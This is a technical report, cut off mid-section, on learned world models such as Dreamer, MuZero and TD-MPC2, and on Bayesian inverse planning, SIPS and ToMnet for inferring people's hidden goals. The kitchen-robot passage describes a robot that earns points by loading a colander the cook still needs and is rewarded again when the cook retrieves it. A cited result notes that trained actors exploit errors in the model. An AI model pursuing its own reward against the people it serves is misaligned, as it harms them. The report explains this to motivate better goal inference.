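# Learned world models as a basis for inferring people's hidden goals and values in multi-agent planning

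## What does a learned world model represent, and whose goals are in it?

In this report, a world model is a neural network that learns to predict future states or observations, and usually rewards, from what has happened so far and the actions an agent might take next. An agent can use the model to test possible actions before taking any of them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of their surroundings, and to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of the early 1990s, in which an agent learned a model from experience and planned with it in the same loop. It also notes that researchers now apply the term to very different systems and agree on no single definition.

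Researchers have built most world models for settings with a single agent, such as a video game, a robot arm, or a simulated animal learning to walk. People are harder to model because what they do next depends on what they want, which cameras can't record. What each part of a world model learns to predict determines whether the model still represents people's goals, and in what form.

### A robot in a kitchen

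Suppose a robot shares a kitchen with one person. Its designers have given it one job, loading the dishwasher, and it earns a point for each used item it loads. The person takes a large pot from a cupboard, fills it with water and sets it on the stove. A colander from lunch is in the sink. The person will need it in ten minutes if they are making pasta, but not if they are making soup.

The robot's camera misses a good deal. It cannot show what is in the fridge, or which dish the person has in mind. The usual formal description of such a situation is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, set out in three lines:

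$$s_t \sim p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad x_t \sim p(x_t \mid s_t), \qquad r_t \sim p(r_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the true state of the kitchen at time $t$, $a_t$ is the robot's action, $x_t$ is the camera image and $r_t$ is the reward. The robot never sees $s_t$, so it must form a belief about it from only the history of images and actions, or at least learn an internal summary that serves the same purpose. This learned summary is the latent state.

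A reward function is a rule that scores states and actions according to what an actor wants. The robot's rule gives one point per item loaded and nothing otherwise. A value function looks further ahead, to the total reward an actor can expect from a state onward:

$$V^{\pi}_{R}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} R(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) \;\Big|\; s_t = s\Big]$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The two labels on $V$ matter more, because a value always depends on both a reward function $R$ and a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions. A colander in the sink has positive value for the robot because the robot can earn a point. For a person about to drain pasta, the same colander has a different value for a different reason.

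### The recurrent state-space model, step by step

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues also introduced the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), the design that most of the later work builds on. Its latent state has a deterministic part and a random part, and they argue that both are needed. In the kitchen, a purely deterministic model can predict only one future, whether pasta, soup or a blur of the two, and a planner can easily exploit its mistakes. A purely random model can represent both futures but has trouble retaining information over many steps, such as the fact that the person filled a pot two minutes ago. In their experiments, planning worked well only with both parts.

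The RSSM became the core of the Dreamer agents. In the third of these, DreamerV3, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, define it with six equations. Writing $\ell_t$ for the whole latent state, the pair $(h_t, z_t)$, they are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:} \quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
\text{encoder:} \quad & z_t \sim q(\,\cdot \mid h_t, x_t) \\
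\text{prior:} \quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid h_t) \\
\text{reward head:} \quad & \hat r_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid \ell_t) \\
\text{continue head:} \quad & \hat c_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid \ell_t) \\
\text{decoder:} \quad & \hat x_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid \ell_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

When the person, with the water heating, reaches towards a shelf, the network first updates its memory $h_t$ from the previous memory, the previous latent and the robot's last action. This update involves no randomness. The encoder then combines the memory with the new camera image and samples a latent $z_t$, which in DreamerV3 consists of 32 variables with 32 possible settings each. The prior predicts that latent from the memory alone, so the model can run with the camera off. Finally, small networks called heads use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image.

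Training adjusts all six parts at once to reduce a weighted sum of three losses. With $Q_t$ for the encoder's distribution over latents and $P_t$ for the prior's, they are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} &= -\sum_{y \in \{x_t,\, r_t,\, c_t\}} \ln p(y \mid \ell_t) \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(Q_t) \,\|\, P_t\,]\big) \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} &= \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,Q_t \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(P_t)\,]\big)
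\end{aligned}
$$

The prediction loss, with weight 1, penalises the heads' prediction errors. The other two losses use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the prior, computed without the current image, with the encoder's distribution, computed with it. The operator sg blocks learning on one side, so the dynamics loss (weight 1) moves the prior towards the encoder's distribution, and the representation loss (weight 0.1) moves the encoder's distribution towards the prior. A floor of 1 nat, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits, switches both losses off when the divergence is below it. Without the floor, the model could make its latents easy to predict by storing almost no information in them.

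The dynamics loss is the main route by which a person's goal could get into such a model. If the person picks up spaghetti when the prior predicted vegetables, the loss is large, and training shifts the memory towards keeping whatever earlier cue would have distinguished the two cases. However, an even choice between two dishes carries only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of surprise, which is below the floor. If nothing else in the scene were uncertain, and the latent recorded the choice only once, this loss would not train the model to predict the choice. In a real kitchen, other surprises at the same moment would usually push the total above the floor.

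So far nothing chooses an action. Dreamer adds two more networks, an actor, which picks actions given the latent state, and a critic, which estimates the return, the discounted sum of rewards to come. Both learn from imagined rollouts. A rollout starts from a latent state that the encoder computed from stored experience. The actor draws an action, the memory moves forward, the prior supplies the next latent in place of the camera, and the reward and continue heads label the result. After 16 steps the rollout ends, and the critic's own estimate $v$ stands in for everything beyond:

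$$R^{\lambda}_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\, v_t + \lambda R^{\lambda}_{t+1}\big), \qquad R^{\lambda}_T = v_T$$

The mixing weight $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on imagined rewards versus the critic. DreamerV3 sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.997, so a reward about 230 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. The critic learns to predict these returns, and the actor learns to favour actions whose returns exceed the critic's prediction, with a small bonus for varying its choices.

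"Planning" covers two different procedures here. The 2018 agent, PlaNet, searches each time it chooses an action. It samples many action sequences, runs each through the model, keeps the best and samples again around them. DreamerV3 simulates outcomes during training, then acts directly from its actor network. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) stresses this difference when it separates planners from trained policies. With one fixed configuration, DreamerV3 beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data, though Scientific American (2025) reported that it needed about nine days of continuous play to find one.

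### Models that never redraw the scene

Reconstructing the image gives a rich training signal, but it also uses model capacity on irrelevant background details. Another family of models drops the decoder. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained their agent MuZero to predict only the reward, the value and the policy that a search through the model would recommend. Its hidden state does not have to match the true state of the environment or hold enough information to reconstruct the observation. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi.

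TD-MPC2 keeps one more target. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, use an encoder, a latent dynamics network, a reward head, a value head and a policy that proposes actions, and they train the first four on

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \lambda^{t}\Big( \|z'_t - \mathrm{sg}(e(x'_t))\|^2 + \mathrm{CE}(\hat r_t, r_t) + \mathrm{CE}(\hat q_t, q_t)\Big)$$

The first term penalizes differences between the predicted latent $z'_t$ and $e(x'_t)$, the encoding of the observation that came next. The other two are cross-entropy errors in predicted reward and value. To act, TD-MPC2 samples action sequences, rolls each forward in latent space, and adds up the predicted rewards plus a value estimate for the final latent state. It used the same hyperparameters for 104 control tasks.

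This choice strongly affects which facts about a person end up in the latent state. A reconstructing model's loss rises whenever its decoder misplaces the person's arm, so training pushes the model to track the person whether or not the robot's reward depends on them. MuZero's hidden state can drop the person if they make no difference to reward, value or recommended move. TD-MPC2's training favors leaving out whatever is hard to predict about the person, since that makes the first term easier to reduce. These conclusions follow from the losses; neither team ran an experiment with a human partner. MuZero's board games do have a second player, but the rules fix the opponent's goal in advance, because one side's win is the other's loss.

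Researchers still disagree about whether world models should reconstruct images. In *New paper: Dreamer-CDP*, the Zenke Lab (2026) presents a Dreamer variant without reconstruction, arguing that redrawing images can tie the agent to rich but irrelevant detail. It notes that earlier reconstruction-free variants had consistently underperformed on hard benchmarks. The Shanghai team agrees that pixel-perfect output is the wrong final aim but would keep reconstruction to trace what a compressed representation has lost. This is useful for checking whether the representation still includes the person.

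*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, which replaces the recurrent state-space model (RSSM) of earlier Dreamers with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Dreamer 4 learns from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play without interacting with the game, and it found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes. Its world model is a bigger advance than that figure suggests. A human player acting inside the model's predictions could complete 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 for the best earlier model. Hafner listed no later Dreamer at the end of November 2026. Other groups still use DreamerV3. *Dreamer-CPC* (2026) gives every agent in a team its own RSSM, and *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026), which studies how to judge when imagined rollouts can be trusted, uses DreamerV3 as one of its four base models.

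### The reward and value heads belong to the agent

In all of these systems, the reward head learns to predict $r_t$, the reward that the agent itself received. The critic learns to predict the return from those rewards under the agent's current policy. Neither estimates what anyone else wants.

In the kitchen example, the agent can easily predict what the person will do without giving any weight to what the person wants. The reward head assigns one point to loading the colander into the dishwasher, so the critic gives a higher rating to states where the colander is within reach. The world model may correctly predict that the person will turn round with a pot of boiling pasta, look in the sink, open the dishwasher and take the colander out again. That prediction contains plenty of information about the person's goal, but it doesn't lower the plan's score. If anything, the critic will rate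 the outcome well, since a colander back in the sink can be loaded again for another point.

One could instead reward the robot for the person's approval, say with a point for each press of a "thanks" button. The reward head would then predict button presses, which are closer to what the person values, but only for the kinds of situation in which the robot had collected them. The critic would still estimate future presses under the robot's own policy. Neither would represent how much the person gains from a full pantry on an evening when nobody presses the button.

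Dreamer 4 comes closer to people's goals than its predecessors because it learns from recordings of people playing. Its policy head starts as an imitation of human Minecraft players, and its reward head learns from 20 tasks that the researchers marked in the recordings using logged game events. Human aims therefore enter the model as labels, but they are the aims of the players whose controls the agent takes over, not those of other people in the scene. The designers also deliberately prevented the parts of the network that predict the next frame from reading the task input, so the agent's current goal can influence the predicted future only through its actions. This is sensible for the agent's own goal, but another person's goal also shapes what happens next, through what that person does.

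### What happens to the person inside the model

A single-agent world model has an input for the robot's action and none for the person's. It therefore has to treat the person the way it treats the boiling water, as something the environment does. Write $b$ for the person's action, $g$ for their goal and $H_t$ for everything the robot has seen and done so far. If the person acts on roughly what the robot can also see, the correct prediction is

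$$p(x_{t+1} \mid H_t, a_t) = \sum_{g} p(g \mid H_t) \sum_{b} \pi_{\text{person}}(b \mid H_t, g)\; p(x_{t+1} \mid H_t, a_t, b)$$

The right-hand side contains the goal and a belief about it, and its sums are what Bayesian goal inference computes explicitly. Training, however, scores only the left-hand side. Suppose the person cooks pasta on seven evenings out of ten. One model could store two goals with weights 0.7 and 0.3, while another could store a regularity about kitchens, that a jar of pasta usually moves after a large pot does. Both models would predict equally well on those evenings.

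*CoDreamer* (2024) includes a baseline of independent DreamerV3 agents, each of which treats the others "as part of the environment" and has no model of them as actors. This approach is known to be unstable. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) explains that when all the agents are learning, their policies keep changing, so the rules of the world and its rewards seem to shift for each agent. *MA-Dreamer* (2022) makes the same point about world models specifically, and *Dreaming Of Others* (2026) addresses the problem by reserving part of the latent state for teammates.

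A person with settled habits poses a milder version of the problem. Their goal tonight is a hidden fact, like the contents of the fridge, and a recurrent memory can in principle infer it from cues. The difficulty arises when a flatmate takes over the cooking. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026), one of the main attractions of world models is that an agent can keep its learned dynamics and swap in a new reward function. This works for the agent's own reward, but once the person's habits are part of the dynamics, a change in the person's goals requires relearning what the model represents as physics.

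The robot's own history also limits what it can learn about the person. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model of how observations respond to actions, a model of how an agent's actions respond to observations, and a model of what the two produce together. A latent state that is sufficient for one of these models may not be sufficient for another. In the paper's example, an agent can either re-toss a hidden coin or leave it alone, and gets a noisy reading each time. If the agent can leave the coin alone indefinitely, it can keep accumulating evidence, so a complete model of the environment needs infinitely many states. But if the coin is paired with a controller that never leaves it alone more than twice in a row, a finite model can predict everything the two produce together. By the same reasoning,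 a compact latent learned from the robot's logs may describe the routine that the robot and person have fallen into. If the robot has never removed a colander during cooking, its logs contain no direct evidence of how the person would react.

An actor trained inside a learned world model will tend to find the model's errors. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) popularised this kind of training and warned that the controller can settle on a policy that looks good under the model but fails in reality, usually because it visits states far from the training data. If the scene includes a person, the model could be wrong about them. For example, if the simulated person always steps aside, the actor will learn to walk straight ahead without yielding.

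### Next action, goal and value

"Modelling the person" can therefore mean several things. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model of another agent very broadly, as a function from the history of interaction to some property of interest, and the properties they list range from future actions to current goals and plans. For a helper robot, three need keeping apart:

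- a prediction of the person's next action, $\hat\pi(b_t \mid H_t)$;
- the person's goal, a parameter $g$ in their own reward function $R_{\text{person}}(s, b; g)$;
- the person's value function, $V_{\text{person}}(s; g)$, the reward they can expect from a state given that goal and the way they act.

Predicting a person's next action is enough for a robot to keep its arm out of the way, but it helps little once circumstances change. If the pasta jar is empty, a predictor fitted to evenings with a full jar has no relevant data, while a robot that represents the person's goal of making pasta can look for another packet. A correct action prediction also doesn't imply a correct goal, because the person fills the pot in exactly the same way for soup.

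Estimating a person's value function requires knowing more than their goal. Suppose two people want to make pasta but have no colander. One can drain the pot using its lid, while the other would scald a hand trying, so the missing colander matters much more to the second person. To infer this, the robot needs to know the goal and the physics of the kitchen, and it needs a model of how each person acts. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) reviews attempts to build such models into robots. It treats these models as a separate kind of world model, concerned with how agents think about the world and each other.

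Accurate prediction does not by itself supply values, even in the simpler case of the agent's own goals. Sommer and Schilling prove that two latent world models can both predict perfectly yet rank the distances to two goals differently. Stretching the latent space along any axis, and adjusting the encoder and the dynamics to compensate, changes the distances but leaves every prediction the same. The problem appears in their test with two rooms and a doorway, where a spot just across the wall is near on the map but can only be reached by a long route. On the longer version of the task, a standard planner that measured progress by distance in latent space succeeded 13.3% of the time. With the same world model and a separately trained value function, it succeeded 73% of the time.

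That value function could learn from recorded paths because the data contain both the places the agent reached and the steps it took to get there. The robot has comparable data about the person in the kitchen only for their next action. If it predicts a reach towards the shelf, the camera shows a second later whether the reach happened, but no later frame shows the person's goal.

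## How can a hidden goal be inferred from behaviour?

A robot can't observe a person's goal directly, so it has to infer the goal from what the person does. This requires an assumption about how goals lead to actions, usually that people tend to do what gets them what they want. For each goal the person might have, the robot can work out what someone with that goal would sensibly do and compare that with what the person did. This procedure is called inverse planning because it reverses planning, which starts with a goal and finds actions to achieve it. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) formulates it as Bayesian inference.

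In the notation of the kitchen example, with $b_k$ for the person's action in state $s_k$ and $g$ for a goal that stays fixed, the rule is

$$P(g \mid b_{1:t}, s_{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(g)\, \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(b_k \mid s_k, g)$$

The left side is the posterior, the probability of each goal given the person's actions so far. $P(g)$ is the prior, the probability of that goal before the person acted. The product is the likelihood, the probability that someone with goal $g$ would have acted this way. The sign $\propto$ means the results still need rescaling to sum to 1 across the goals.

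The prior can come from habit, such as pasta on seven evenings out of ten. The likelihood takes more work, because it comes from planning in a model of the world. Write $Q_g(s,b)$ for the total reward the person can expect from taking action $b$ now and pursuing $g$ afterwards:

$$Q_g(s,b) = R_{\text{person}}(s,b;g) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,b)\, V_{\text{person}}(s';g)$$

The term $p(s' \mid s,b)$ is the world model, which gives the probability that the person's action leads to each next state. A second formula turns these values into probabilities of action:

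$$\pi(b \mid s,g) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,b)\big)}{\sum_{b'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,b')\big)}$$

This is Boltzmann rationality, which *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still calls the standard model of human decision-making. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks better actions. At $\beta = 0$ the person acts at random, and at very high $\beta$ they nearly always take the best action. The relative odds of two actions depend only on their difference in value, so an action worth $\delta$ more than another is $e^{\beta\delta}$ times as likely.

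Filling a large pot is equally useful for pasta and for soup, so the two likelihoods are equal and the robot's belief stays at 0.7 and 0.3. Taking the colander out of the sink is much more useful to someone making pasta, so it shifts the belief sharply toward pasta.

### Two ends of a corridor

In a smaller example, a person stands in the middle of a corridor and wants to reach either A, at the left end, or B, at the right end. Each goal has a prior probability of 0.5. Each step has a reward of −1, with no discounting.

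Suppose the person wants B, which is $d$ steps away. If they step right and carry on, the whole walk costs $d$. If they step left, they pay 1 for the step and then have $d+1$ steps to go, which makes $d+2$. A step towards the goal is therefore always worth 2 more than a step away. With $\beta = 1$,

$$\pi(\text{right} \mid B) = \frac{e^{-d}}{e^{-d} + e^{-(d+2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88, \qquad \pi(\text{right} \mid A) \approx 0.12$$

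The person takes one step right. The priors are equal and cancel, so the posterior probability of B is $0.88/(0.88+0.12) = 0.88$. A second step right raises it to $0.88^2/(0.88^2+0.12^2)$, or about 0.98.

If the robot instead assumes a less reliable person, with $\beta = 0.25$, the probability of a step right falls to 0.62 for someone who wants B and rises to 0.38 for someone who wants A. After two steps right, the probability that the person wants B is only 0.73. In general, $n$ steps right multiply the odds on B by $e^{2\beta n}$, so at $\beta = 0.25$ the person must take eight steps right before the robot is as confident as it was after two with the original $\beta$.

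Both calculations use the same corridor and the same walk, but the robot assumes something different about the person in each. A robot that waits until it is 95% sure before it helps would therefore set off after two steps in one case and six in the other.

The walk alone can't show which value of $\beta$ is right, because $\beta$ always appears multiplied by the rewards. A person with $\beta = 0.25$ who minds each step four times as much produces exactly the same probabilities as a person with $\beta = 1$. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating $\beta$ requires a calibration reward function, meaning some choices for which the researchers already know what the person wants. When such choices are available, using them to fit $\beta$ is worthwhile. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fitted $\beta$ to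 simulated people and recovered their rewards better than with a default value. A default that was too low distorted the inferred rewards but did little harm to behaviour based on them.

A single rationality parameter also captures only one kind of error. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a simulated walker who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a nearby reward because the better one is beyond that range. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one. Across the paper's test environments, assuming the wrong kind of error harmed inference far more than the errors themselves did.

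### Detours in a maze

Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in this way. They showed 16 volunteers short animations of a dot, introduced as an alien, moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. Each animation paused part-way, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was. The researchers then compared the models' predictions with those ratings.

Some mazes had a solid wall across the direct route, and others had a wall with a gap. When the alien walked around a solid wall, the volunteers rated A and B about equally likely. When it took the same path past a wall with a gap, they rated B lower, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. Inverse planning reproduces this judgement because it compares the path taken with the paths available. A simpler rule that uses only the last movement does not reproduce it.

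The detours also showed how much the results depend on the assumed form of the goal. A model with one fixed goal could explain a detour only as noise. It fitted the ratings best at $\beta = 0.5$, with a cross-validated correlation of 0.82. A model in which the alien sometimes changes its mind could explain the same detour as sensible behaviour, and it fitted best at $\beta = 2$, with a correlation of 0.97. The gap was wider when other volunteers saw a whole path and then judged what the alien had wanted earlier on, with correlations of 0.57 for the fixed-goal model and 0.95 for the changing-goal model. In a third experiment, with repeated trips through the same midpoint, a model that included a stop along the way did best. A fitted $\beta$ therefore reflects both a person's carelessness and whatever the model has left out about their goals.

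The last-movement rule also did well in the first experiment, at 0.96, because most of the paths were easy to read. All of these figures measure agreement with human guesses, not how often those guesses are correct. The researchers also wrote the maze's rules and the penalty for each movement into the models by hand, which is easy for a maze but much harder for a kitchen.

### Planning for every possible goal

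In the corridor, $Q_g$ takes one line of arithmetic, but in most settings the observer has to solve a complete planning problem for every goal on its list. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested how badly this scales, using Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning as the comparison method. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function from behaviour, and the Bayesian version returns a probability for each candidate. The comparison method used value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state from its neighbours until the values settle. One of the test problems, about attacks on computer servers, has 20 possible goals and around $10^{30}$ states. On many of the problems, value iteration hadn't settled after a million iterations.

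Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) is an algorithm based on the observation that people don't plan everything in advance. It models a person who does a limited amount of searching for a plan, carries out the partial plan, and searches again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. An observer who assumes this doesn't need to compute complete plans either. SIPS keeps a set of weighted hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When a new observation arrives, SIPS runs another short search for a hypothesis only if its plan has no action for the current situation. It then multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that it would have produced the observation. If a few hypotheses end up with nearly all the weight, SIPS drops those with low weights and copies those with high weights. A goal's estimated posterior probability is the share of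 the total weight held by hypotheses with that goal.

This also changes what counts as a mistake. Under Boltzmann rationality each bad step is a separate slip, so in the corridor a step right followed by a step left brings the belief back to exactly even. But when a person who plans turns back, they have usually noticed something. In one of the test mazes, a character collects a key, finds that it needs another one to reach the blue gem, and goes back for it. Human observers then switched their guess to the blue gem, and the SIPS estimate shifted the same way, while the Boltzmann method kept a high probability on the yellow gem. Over ten paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, SIPS had a correlation of 0.89 with the average judgements of eight people, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann method.

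The next table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path, and its average computing time per step. The last column shows a version of the Boltzmann method that is given the paths in advance, which would be impossible in real use, and concentrates its computation on them.

| Problem | Goals | SIPS | Bayesian inverse RL | Same, with paths known in advance |
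|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.16 s | 86%, 0.12 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74%, 0.86 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Block Words | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

The 33% and 5% are what guessing would give, because value iteration never produced usable values on those problems. On the tiny Taxi problem, where it did produce them, the older method was faster and more accurate than SIPS. The last column is also ahead of SIPS in every row. The table is therefore good evidence that partial planning saves computation, but weaker evidence that it describes the actors better, particularly because the imperfect paths came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes. A more informative test used paths from five human players, whose way of planning nobody had specified. SIPS ranked the true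 goal first in 79% of cases in the gem mazes and 73% in Block Words.

*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) still builds on SIPS, with $\beta$ set to 0.5 in advance rather than fitted to the participants. The main limit of SIPS is that someone has to list the possible goals beforehand. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) notes that most Bayesian methods share this limit, and infers short computer programs as goals instead. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) extends SIPS by guessing goals from surface cues and then testing the guesses by inverse planning. In its example, a player spelling a word with lettered blocks has stacked up "ink". "Pink" is an obvious guess until the player puts a T on top of the P, which would be pointless if the player needed that P next.

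### Networks that learn to infer

All of these methods plan while they watch. The alternative is to do the work beforehand by training a neural network on a large number of solved cases, which researchers call amortised inference. One draws a goal from the prior, lets a planner act on it, records both, and repeats this many times. The network $q$ then sees only the behaviour and learns to output a probability for each goal. If its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true goal, then on average

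$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(g \mid b_{1:t}, s_{1:t})\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big[P(g \mid b_{1:t}, s_{1:t}) \,\|\, q(g \mid b_{1:t}, s_{1:t})\big]\Big] + \text{constant}$$

The constant doesn't depend on the network, so the loss is lowest when the output equals the exact posterior. After training, inference takes a single pass through the network.

That posterior is exact only for the simulated population. A network trained on corridor walkers with $\beta = 1$ learns to give B a probability of 0.98 after two steps right. It will give the same probability for a walker with $\beta = 0.25$, for whom 0.73 is correct. The assumption about reliability remains, but it's now in the training data, where it's harder to find and change.

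*Machine Theory of Mind*, by Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), introduced ToMnet, the best-known network of this type. It is named after "theory of mind", psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. One part of ToMnet compresses an actor's past episodes into a short vector describing its character. A second part compresses the current episode into another vector, and a third uses both vectors to predict what the actor will do. The researchers built in no assumption that actors plan or have rewards.

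The ToMnet researchers began with actors that have no goals and choose each movement with fixed probabilities. The exact Bayesian answer is known for these actors, and ToMnet's predictions came close to it. Each network did best on the kind of actor it had been trained on. The researchers then used actors that want one of four objects in a small grid and take the best route to it. ToMnet could use an actor's earlier episodes to predict its next move and which object it would end up taking, which in this game amounts to its goal. When the researchers limited the character vector to two numbers, actors with the same favourite object clustered together, even when the network had been trained to predict only next moves.

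Another test included some actors that were heavily penalised for walking and so usually took whatever was nearest. If an actor had made a long trip for the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange again from anywhere. If it had taken a nearby green object, ToMnet predicted that it would again take something nearby, which is sensible because a short trip is weak evidence of a preference for green.

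*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest evidence of how much accuracy a network loses by never planning. In its game, Alice wants to put two of ten blocks side by side, which allows 45 goals, and Bob tries either to help or to hinder her without knowing which pair she wants. To work out Bob's aim, the observer must consider 90 combinations of Alice's goal and Bob's aim. The researchers trained a network to suggest Alice's likely goals, then used a planner to check how well each suggestion explained the moves. The network alone was right only about 17% of the time, but when the planner checked 6 of the 90 combinations, the method was about as accurate as checking all of them. A ToMnet trained on the same task did much worse. This suggests that the network's guesses don't need to be very accurate if something else tests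 them, although the planner that tested them here had also generated the behaviour.

Later systems often skip the check and rely on labels. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses true labels from the cooperative cooking game Overcooked to train a network that outputs the probability of each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trains a small transformer on a simulated household in which a person makes vague requests such as "could you pass that from the sofa?". The network must predict the task the person has in mind before choosing an action. It succeeded 64.5% of the time on average and outperformed networks that went straight from request to action. Both methods depend on a simulator to supply the correct labels, which would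 not be available in a real kitchen.

With a large language model, a system can infer goals without the labels or the planner. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model describes what a person would plausibly do under each candidate goal, and the system scores how well each description fits what the person did. These scores replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule. *MindZero* (2026) trains a language model to output the candidate goals and their probabilities directly. The link from goals to actions then comes from what the language model has learned about people and is not summarised by a single number like $\beta$.

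### What a learned world model supplies

A learned world model, a network that learns from experience, can supply the term $p(s' \mid s,b)$ in the formula for $Q_g$. Baker and colleagues instead wrote this term by hand as the rules of a maze, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote it in a formal planning language, listing the conditions and effects of every action.

In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm received recordings of a task, with no rewards and no record of the actions behind them. It learned a latent dynamics model from its own attempts, inferred a reward function from the recordings, and planned with both. In under 40 minutes, it learned to pick up an object and place it correctly, succeeding 82% of the time at its best checkpoint. Without the planner, its success rate fell to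 16%. A version with neither the planner nor the dynamics model never succeeded at any task on the real robots.

To infer the reward, however, they had to assume how the demonstrator behaves. Their method looks for

$$\arg\max_{r}\; \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r] - \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \Big)$$

that is, for a reward function under which the demonstrator does as well as possible compared with the best alternative policy. This takes the demonstrator to be optimal, which corresponds to a $\beta$ without limit. The assumption is reasonable for someone deliberately demonstrating a task, and much less so for someone cooking after a long day. The dynamics model could not have supplied a better one, since its training loss contains only observed transitions and would be the same whatever the demonstrator wanted.

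World models don't contain this link for their own agent either. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes how a predictive model becomes a policy when someone supplies a goal, for instance as a target latent state, and a planner looks for actions whose predicted results come close to it. Given a person's goal, the same procedure finds the best action for that goal. It doesn't determine how often the person takes that action, so even a perfect model of the corridor is equally compatible with 0.98 and 0.73.

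There is a further obstacle when the person is standing beside the robot. Han and colleagues' dynamics model predicts the results of the robot's own actions, which is enough when the robot will perform the demonstrated task itself. Inverse planning for the cook requires predicting the results of the cook's actions, but the single-agent models described earlier don't take those actions as input.

The other obstacle is that people plan with their own picture of the world, which may be out of date. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested this by sometimes swapping objects while an actor wasn't looking. ToMnet's input included the swap, but it still predicted that the actor would head for the old location. It had learned this from the behaviour of actors with a limited view. An inverse planner that uses the robot's own world model assumes that the person shares that model, so making the model more accurate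 can make the planner's inferences worse. Suppose the person in the maze walks around the wall because they never noticed the gap. A robot whose model includes the gap will take the detour as evidence that they don't want B.

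## Does a model come to represent other people's goals without being told to?

ToMnet grouped its actors by favourite object even when it was trained only to predict their next moves. But it had a dedicated component for summarising an actor's past, which an ordinary world model lacks. In theory, any predictor with a memory will still form such a summary if it is trained on enough different people, because it can't predict them well otherwise.

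### The argument from prediction

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the argument for memory-based meta-learning, which means training a network with memory on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one without changing its weights. Here each task is a partner. Write $\theta$ for whatever distinguishes one partner from another, including their goal. Each training episode draws a partner with probability $P(\theta)$, records the partner's actions $b_{1:T}$, and penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability $q$ that it gave them. The average penalty is

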